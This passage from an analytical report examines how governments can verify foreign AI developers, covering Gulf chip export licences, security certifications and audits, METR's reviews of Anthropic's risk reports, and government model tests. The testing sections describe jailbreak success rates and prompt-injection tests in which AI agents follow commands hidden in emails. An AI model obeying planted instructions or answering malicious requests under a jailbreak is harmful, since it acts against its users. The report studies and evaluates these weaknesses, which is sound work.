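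Some figures became public because Microsoft chose to release them. In November 2025 it reported that, under licences from the Biden administration, it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model, in the UAE. That September it had received permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. The chips were for Microsoft's own data centres, so the figures do not show what G42 held or how G42 used its own machines.

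### The licences of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the US government authorised sales directly to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 has at least twice the total processing performance of an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded the ordinary cap the tier rule would have set for its entire country.

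The Commerce Department described the conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It wrote that the Bureau was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the parties were still settling some details when the approvals came out. The department promised to monitor compliance continuously but did not commit to publishing any results.

The Saudi approval rested on even less public evidence. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had launched Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, only six months earlier. Unlike G42, Humain had no investments from years of business with China that it could sell, and it had no record of handling advanced chips under American conditions. Officials must have relied mostly on its plans, its owner and whatever the Saudi government promised.

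The figure of 35,000 is also a maximum. It does not show how many chips either company has ordered, received or switched on, and the announcement included no delivery schedule. Nvidia and the server makers know what they have shipped, and the Bureau can require reports from them and from the buyers. Everyone else depends on what these parties choose to disclose, as with Microsoft's figures.

The table sets out who is in a position to check each of the main commitments in the Gulf arrangements.

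| Commitment | Who can check it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| G42 removes Chinese equipment | G42, Microsoft where its staff have access, and any US inspectors G42 admits | G42's statements |
| G42 sells its Chinese investments | The buyers, and officials with access to ownership records | The announced sale, but not always who ultimately owns the buyer |
| G42 keeps the assurance agreement with Microsoft | The two companies, and the governments to the extent the companies inform them | A general description |
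| G42 and Humain buy no more than their allowance | The sellers and the Bureau | The ceiling |
| G42 and Humain meet the security requirements | The companies, and the Bureau through visits and records | That requirements exist |
| G42 and Humain report to the Bureau | The Bureau | That a duty to report exists |

A host government would normally provide useful additional evidence, which is why the 2024 programme requires its assurances as well as the company's own. In the Gulf cases, the government and the company are hard to separate, because the Emirati national security adviser chairs G42 and the Saudi crown prince chairs Humain. Their involvement gives both states a great deal to lose if a company under their control diverts chips. But it also means that an Emirati or Saudi official who found a violation would have to bypass one of the most powerful people in the country to report it.

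### What the leverage bought

Supporters of these arrangements can point to real changes. Before it received chips of its own, G42 gave up investments, replaced equipment that presumably still worked and let an American executive onto its board. These steps were a sacrifice for G42 and would have been a greater one for a company that planned to keep serving Chinese partners, so they are better evidence than a signature on a non-binding declaration. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the November approvals as a regulatory precedent for American dealings over AI.

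The Gulf companies also want far more than the first allowance of 35,000 chips. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Approving chips in stages lets American officials see how a company handles one delivery before they permit the next. They can also threaten to refuse more chips, but that threat will weaken if Chinese chips catch up or once G42 has as much computing power as it wants.

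The changes are mainly evidence about incentives. G42 turned away from Huawei because American chips were worth more to it than Chinese ones, as Peng more or less acknowledged, and it could turn back if that changed. Selling shares does not necessarily end a relationship, since the buyer may have the same ultimate owners as the seller. A government that wants the change to last has to keep checking after the sale.

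Critics doubt that it will. Their complaint about secrecy is the easiest to establish, since people outside the negotiations know the conditions on the two licences only from a few words in a press release. There are fair reasons to keep part of the conditions confidential. Publishing a floor plan or a list of network defences would help the people the conditions are meant to stop, and some customers have a legitimate interest in privacy. But these reasons don't apply to the number of chips delivered, the dates of inspections or whether a company passed them.

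The American government has already published conditions for a less trusted group of buyers. For certain chip exports to China, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires customer screening and laboratory tests, and caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Researchers can read those terms and debate whether they are strict enough, which they can't do with the terms for two companies that Washington describes as partners.

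Politics clearly influenced the Gulf decisions as well. To justify the approvals, the Commerce Department cited American AI dominance and partnership agreements with the two governments, but nothing that either company had done. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, credited sustained engagement between the UAE and the United States, and also mentioned Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories. Those may be good reasons to sell chips to a country, but they are not evidence that a company guards its servers well.

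The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, had put $2 billion into a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family. The investment became public two weeks before the May 2025 agreement on chips. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. But the published record does not show how much the American approval of G42 rested on inspections, which an allied government would want to know before relying on that approval.

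The charge that officials seldom enforce such conditions is harder to judge. The Bureau's record on end-use checks and licence conditions is worrying, but the Gulf licences are few, large and closely watched in Washington, so they may well get more attention than an ordinary shipment. The Bureau had no obligation to announce any violation it may have found and corrected at G42 or Humain, so outsiders cannot distinguish a company that has kept every condition from one that nobody has inspected.

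The November 2026 rule reduces this reliance on private bargains a little. Data centres must now investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners to comply with the new limit on serving companies from China and other embargoed countries. That duty is public and applies to G42, Humain and their competitors alike. But the operator still does the investigating, and the Bureau will usually learn of a careless or dishonest answer only if it examines the records or someone inside the company talks.

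## Security certificates, attack tests and audits

Outsiders can also examine a developer's records. Cloud companies and AI developers have paid outside firms to do this for years, because business customers want proof of good security before they hand over their data. An official who asks a foreign developer how it would protect a model's weights will probably receive security certificates.

### Three common certificates

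SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes the system it wants assessed and lists its controls, such as removing a departing employee's access within a day. An accounting firm then tests those controls against the institute's criteria. For a Type I report, the accountants assess the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The report gives the firm's opinion and lists any exceptions, and companies normally show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

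The accountants test many controls on samples, which is a reasonable way to find sloppy habits but a very poor way to find a single deliberate act. Suppose a developer changed its employees' access rights 5,000 times in a year, and the accountants pick 25 of those changes at random. If 10% of the changes broke the rules, the accountants have a 93% chance of finding at least one. If 1% did, the chance falls to 22%. If one employee once gave himself permission to copy a model's weights, the chance that the sample includes that change is 1 in 200.

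ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks, decides which of the standard's 93 listed controls apply, and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. A certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. It states which part of the company it covers, which may be a single product or office.

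FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. Its High level is for unclassified data whose loss could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and it requires a service to satisfy about 400 controls. An accredited assessor tests the controls and tries to break in, then repeats part of the work every year. A federal agency reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP is the most demanding of the three, but a foreign developer with no federal customers would rarely apply.

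In all three cases, the company normally pays its own assessor and can hire a different one next time. Professional bodies can discipline careless assessors, which helps, but an assessor known for giving failing results would soon lose clients.

The company also decides what the assessor examines. In 2025 US agencies gained access to Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon and Google cloud services with FedRAMP High approval. That approval covered the services on which agencies ran the models, and was no evidence about the machines on which Anthropic trained them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or weight storage exposed. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

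Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, as Amazon and Microsoft do. The companies may well deserve them. But an American official's main worry about a Chinese company is usually that its government could order it to help, and the assessors who issue these documents don't test for that. They also don't test whether the company would resell chips or what it does before it releases a dangerous model.

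### Levels defined by the attacker

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to keep out. They also identified 38 distinct routes of attack and estimated which attackers could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

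| Level | Attacker the developer should withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
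| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

This is much closer to what an official wants to know. If she fears that a rival state's intelligence service will steal the weights, a developer at level 3 is not secure enough, however many controls it has documented. But the levels are hard to verify. An assessor can confirm that a company encrypts its weights and limits who may copy them, but has to judge whether those measures would stop a thousand attackers with a billion dollars.

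Developers seldom claim a RAND level outright. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in February 2025, recommends level 2 for models that could help with certain weapons and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The framework includes no outside finding that Google meets these targets. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It excluded from this claim states that target the company specifically and employees who already have, or can request, special access to the systems that handle weights. The claim is roughly equivalent to level 3 against outsiders and somewhat less against insiders.

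No developer appears to have published an independent assessment placing it at any of the five levels. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, the speaker had to give a personal estimate of the labs' levels because they were not publicly stated. Level 5 is probably some way off. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns Level 5 into requirements for data centres, is a first revision.

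So a government that insists on level 5 before sharing weights is asking a foreign developer for security that no American developer has shown it can achieve. It could more reasonably ask whether the recipient is at least as secure as the supplier, since a thief will target whichever company protects the weights less well. Even that comparison requires an assessor who has examined both companies.

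Know-how is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to methods for improving models, and lists 44 routes of attack. Some of these methods can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and an assessor who samples access records is unlikely to notice such a leak.

### Trying to break in

In an attack test, the developer hires a team, or a government sends one, to try to break into the developer's systems and reach an agreed target, such as a file standing in for the model weights. The team doesn't have to rely on the company's description of its controls, so it can exploit weaknesses missing from that description, such as a forgotten server.

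In 2023 a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency broke into another federal agency's network, with permission from a few of that agency's managers. The team got in through an unpatched web server, and the agency's defenders didn't notice for about five months. Federal agencies have to follow the same catalogue of controls that FedRAMP draws on, so the agency presumably had extensive documentation on patching and monitoring.

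An example with invented numbers shows why an official should value such a test. Suppose a good team breaks into 90% of weakly defended developers and 30% of well-defended ones. A well-defended developer is then seven times as likely as a weakly defended one to keep the team out (70% against 10%). Suppose also that 95% of well-defended developers and 80% of weakly defended ones can obtain a SOC 2 report. A well-defended developer is then only about 1.2 times as likely to obtain one, so the report should barely change the official's mind.

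The result of an attack test depends heavily on the team and its rules. Commercial tests often last a few weeks, and clients commonly forbid the team to bribe staff, threaten them or disrupt important systems. A foreign intelligence service has no such limits and can keep trying. If a team of five fails to break in after three weeks, that is some evidence about levels 2 and 3 on RAND's scale but almost none about level 5. The developer can also commission several tests and show officials only the one it passed.

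An official should ask for the full report of an attack test, including how long the attackers had, what was off limits and whether the defenders knew about the test in advance. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important banks to undergo tests modelled on real attackers, normally every three years, and a public authority checks their scope. A similar rule for anyone who receives model weights would stop the developer from choosing an easy test.

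### The theft from Microsoft's cloud

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion (CSRB)*. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, whose department licenses chip exports. Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* reports that the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

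Microsoft's online office services had SOC 2 reports, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a FedRAMP approval at the time. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired. With it they could forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, and because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, the forged tokens also opened business and government mailboxes. The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, using detailed logs it paid extra for, and alerted Microsoft.

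The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the board's conclusion that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft had stopped replacing the consumer keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had not yet automated the process. When the board reported in April 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

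Assessors ask how companies manage their keys, so they might have been expected to catch this failure. Perhaps the consumer system was outside the scope of their assessment, or their sample of keys didn't include an old one. The case shows that one of the world's best-resourced technology companies could hold all the usual certificates for years while making a basic mistake that an intelligence service could exploit. It doesn't prove that certified companies are no safer than others, because nobody publishes break-in rates for the two groups.

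The board's findings were better evidence about Microsoft than any certificate. Its investigators could ask about culture and priorities, compare Microsoft with its competitors and publish critical findings. But they could investigate only after the theft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors check AI developers' safety and security claims before anything goes wrong, using access to each company's internal records, systems and staff. They argue that audits should cover the whole company because a study of its best-known product can be accurate and still miss a riskier model used only by employees, or a copy of the model weights in a customer's data centre.

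They distinguish four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, selected documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
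| 2, moderate | Months | Partial view inside key systems, computing records, past incidents, staff across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
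| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, hardware samples | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The group estimates, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 at least $1 million, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. These sums are small next to the price of thousands of advanced chips. Time and technology are harder constraints than money. In January 2026, the group thought auditors could already work at level 1. It thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

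At levels 1 and 2, the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That may be acceptable when a business is choosing between two well-known suppliers, but it is a serious problem when an official is trying to find out whether a foreign developer is deceiving people. A level 2 audit could still show her that the company follows its own security rules and holds back models that fail its tests, which is useful if she is worried about theft or careless releases. If she worries that the managers have secretly agreed to give the model weights to a ministry, she would need at least level 3, and probably level 4.

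The group proposes that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion and report it, as financial auditors already do. This would help at every level, because a developer could no longer keep a clean record by showing auditors only the parts of its work that would pass inspection.

Several of the contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or hope to, so they stand to gain if governments adopt the idea. But they are fairly open about the weaknesses of the cheaper levels, which sellers would normally play down. The framework concentrates on developers that keep their weights private, and much of it would need rewriting for those that publish them, as many Chinese developers do.

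### METR at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, has provided the best public example of such an audit so far. It has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of Anthropic's own models several times, on different terms.

Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's staff acknowledged that their methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

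*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, and did neither. But if a company can quietly stop publication, the reviews that appear will tend to be ones it finds acceptable, so even an honest and favourable review is weaker evidence than it looks.

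The next assessment had better terms. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

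METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In the main analysis, scores on a combined index of many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other reasonable ways of fitting the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI.

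Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the earlier rate, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

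The public sentence was arguably true, but it left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she concludes from that text that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that threshold met in an amended securities filing, citing what it expected from future models.

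Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, but it also suits the company. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

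But METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A foreign government reading the assessment therefore knows roughly how much it is taking on trust. It could not learn this from a supplier's web page summarising a SOC 2 report.

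The assessment would fall near level 2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues for its length and its use of internal records, though it covered only one question. It helps show whether Anthropic is candid about risk, but a foreign official would need other evidence to judge whether Anthropic could keep a spy away from its weights.

### Audits by law in Illinois

METR could do this work because Anthropic invited it. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, will require a similar audit of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California and New York have comparable laws that don't require an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

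Each developer must publish a framework covering how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. An independent auditor checks once a year whether the developer has complied with it. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not tie the fee to the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may insist that the auditor read sensitive papers on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

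These rules address several weaknesses of the METR arrangement, since the developer can't decline the audit or suppress the result, but two others remain. The developer writes the framework that the auditor checks it against, much as a company chooses its own controls for SOC 2, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The law also entitles state officials only to a redacted report, so an Illinois regulator may know less about a developer than the auditor the developer paid.

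The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, an omission that matters a great deal abroad. A French official who worries that Washington might make an American developer misuse its models will find nothing about this in an Illinois audit, because the auditor has no duty to examine it.

Other lawmakers are considering audits too. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would have the federal government license auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. Licensing would help a foreign government judge a report signed by a firm it has never heard of.

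### When the developer is abroad

On paper, the Illinois law reaches almost any major developer in the world, because it applies wherever people in the state can use the model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law's audit provisions set no rule on the auditor's nationality, so a Chinese developer could hire a Chinese firm, provided that the firm was competent and independent. But people in Illinois might not be able to check how independent the firm was, since the state's officials have no power to enter offices in China.

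Secrecy laws make audits harder. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. Private investigators also face risks. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks on companies, and detained five employees. An auditor in Beijing who found that a developer worked for the army might reasonably hesitate to write it down. The Illinois law allows redactions to protect trade secrets or US national security but does not mention other countries' secrets, so a developer could be unable to obey both Illinois and Chinese law.

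Democracies also have laws that can limit foreign audits. A 1968 French law restricts what companies may give foreign authorities outside treaty channels. The United States treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country, so a French auditor might need a licence to look closely at an American developer. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask for the full METR report and subpoena Anthropic if necessary, an option the French parliament does not have.

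Financial auditing shows what it can take to overcome these barriers. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the accountants of every company listed on a US stock exchange, wherever they work. For more than a decade China refused the board full access, citing state secrets. In December 2020 Congress threatened to ban companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their accountants for three years in a row. China agreed to give access in August 2022. More than thirty inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined.

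China relented because its companies stood to lose their American investors. A government that controls advanced chips has similar leverage over developers that want them, and can require an audit by a firm it chooses as a condition of sale. The seven poor audits also show the risk of accepting a foreign auditor's signature before anyone has inspected the auditor.

Governments already accept some foreign assessments. The bodies that accredit ISO/IEC 27001 assessors recognise one another's work, so a certificate from an accredited assessor in Shanghai should be accepted in London. FedRAMP has no such arrangement with foreign schemes and relies on its own assessors. France's SecNumCloud standard, unlike ISO/IEC 27001, includes nationality requirements. The French cybersecurity agency grants the label only to cloud providers that are based in the EU and whose non-European shareholders together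 hold no more than 39%. These rules address the fear that a foreign government could compel a provider to act, but they also exclude American and Chinese providers whose servers might be just as secure.

### What developers outside the United States have opened up

Several foreign developers have published safety frameworks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published one in June 2024 and promised to assess its most advanced models every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. Cohere in Canada and G42 in Abu Dhabi followed in February 2025. Mistral in France and Zhipu in China had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks by February 2025, but both missed the deadline.

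In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety and protect their data. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing severe risks. These documents show that people in Chinese AI take the dangers seriously, or at least that they know what foreign readers want to see. An official would still need someone to check whether the companies keep these promises and follow these methods.

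Few outsiders have had the chance to study a developer's internal records. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can test the models, but no one can learn from the weights who uses the company's data centres or what it has agreed with its government. No Chinese developer appears to have let a foreign auditor study its internal records as METR studied Anthropic's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and Amazon is the only other company METR names as a partner in its pilot risk assessments. All five are American. METR may not have approached anyone else, and a developer in Hangzhou or Paris could have good reasons to keep its secrets from an American group. Before treating the lack of an audit as a bad sign, an official should find out whether anyone offered the developer one on terms it could lawfully accept.

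## Tests of a developer's models

Outsiders don't need a developer's permission to test a model it has released. An American official who could never get an auditor into DeepSeek's office in Hangzhou can download its latest model and have test results within weeks. The American and British governments and several private firms run such tests, which have produced some of the most detailed public evidence about Chinese developers. But the tests examine the companies' products, so they support conclusions about the companies only indirectly.

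### Four kinds of test

The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu and describes the test methods in detail.

Testers measure dangerous abilities by giving a model tasks that a criminal or a hostile state would want done. In ExploitBench, a set of such tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, with up to 16 milestones for each, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57%.

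A model may be able to do something dangerous and still refuse. CAISI sent each model 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, then repeated them with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing. It used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building real attacks with no stated bad intent. The second result is more worrying because a real attacker has no reason to reveal his intent. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored those answers for willingness and detail but didn't check whether they were correct.

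AI agents read emails and documents on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide a command in an email, and a badly defended agent will carry it out as if the user had given it. To test for this, CAISI built a simulated office with invented messages, calendar entries and files, hid commands in them, and counted how often each agent followed them. CAISI chose from 31 public attacks, and none of those it used worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system devised new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

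To measure political bias, testers ask about sensitive subjects and count how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the answers match. In late 2025, CAISI did this in four languages with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model's answers matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

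Researchers outside the West also run tests of this kind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which applies the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, covers hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

### How access changes the test

If a developer offers only a public interface, testers can send questions and read the answers but can't see what produced them. Hidden instructions might shape the answers, and filters might block certain requests. The developer can also change the model overnight, and can see who is asking if the testers use an account in their own name.

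When a developer releases a model's weights, testers can run the model on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The developer can't watch or interfere, and other researchers can repeat the tests on the same weights. Testers can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as an attacker would. CAISI didn't do this, and describes its misuse results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

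Testers can learn more about a closed model if its developer cooperates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models normally run behind filters, but CAISI measured their abilities on versions with those filters turned off. Some developers also let testers examine a model before its release. Testing is most useful then, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights, because no one can withdraw them afterwards. However, the developer may keep changing the model until launch.

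Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The assessment covers only a few hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

### What the American government found

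CAISI published its first big evaluation of a Chinese developer in September 2025. It ran 19 sets of tests on three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

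NIST also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference is real, but the ratio alone could make these narratives seem more common than they are.

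The evaluations of 2026 were less one-sided. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. To combine many tests into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

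DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tasks that no developer could have trained on. The gap between their results is a reason to discount self-reported scores, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek is unusually dishonest, because almost every developer shows its best results.

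Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model at hacking that summer. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into. Still, Kimi K3 attempted everything the testers asked, and its safeguards never stopped it.

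### Fair comparisons and interested testers

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the 2025 evaluation a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also decides which foreign companies may have American chips. CAISI has interests of its own, since its published duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to have published a reply to the evaluations, so critics have to judge them by their methods.

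NIST's announcement that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones was easy to criticize, because it was based on a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's main model, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* also highlights the comparison. The choice was defensible, because a buyer wants the cheapest model that does the job, but the result depended heavily on one product's price. In the 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests.

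CAISI published both that result and the finding that GLM-5.2 resisted planted instructions fairly well, though neither supports the claim that American AI is better in every way. This is decent evidence that CAISI's staff report what they measure, regardless of what the secretary's office adds.

The safety comparisons are harder to interpret. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their usual filters on and the Chinese open-weight models without any added filters. A company that installs an open model on its own servers gets it without added filters, so the comparison is appropriate for that buyer. It is a less fair measure of how careful the developers are, because Z.ai may well run filters on its own service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the developers' own services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

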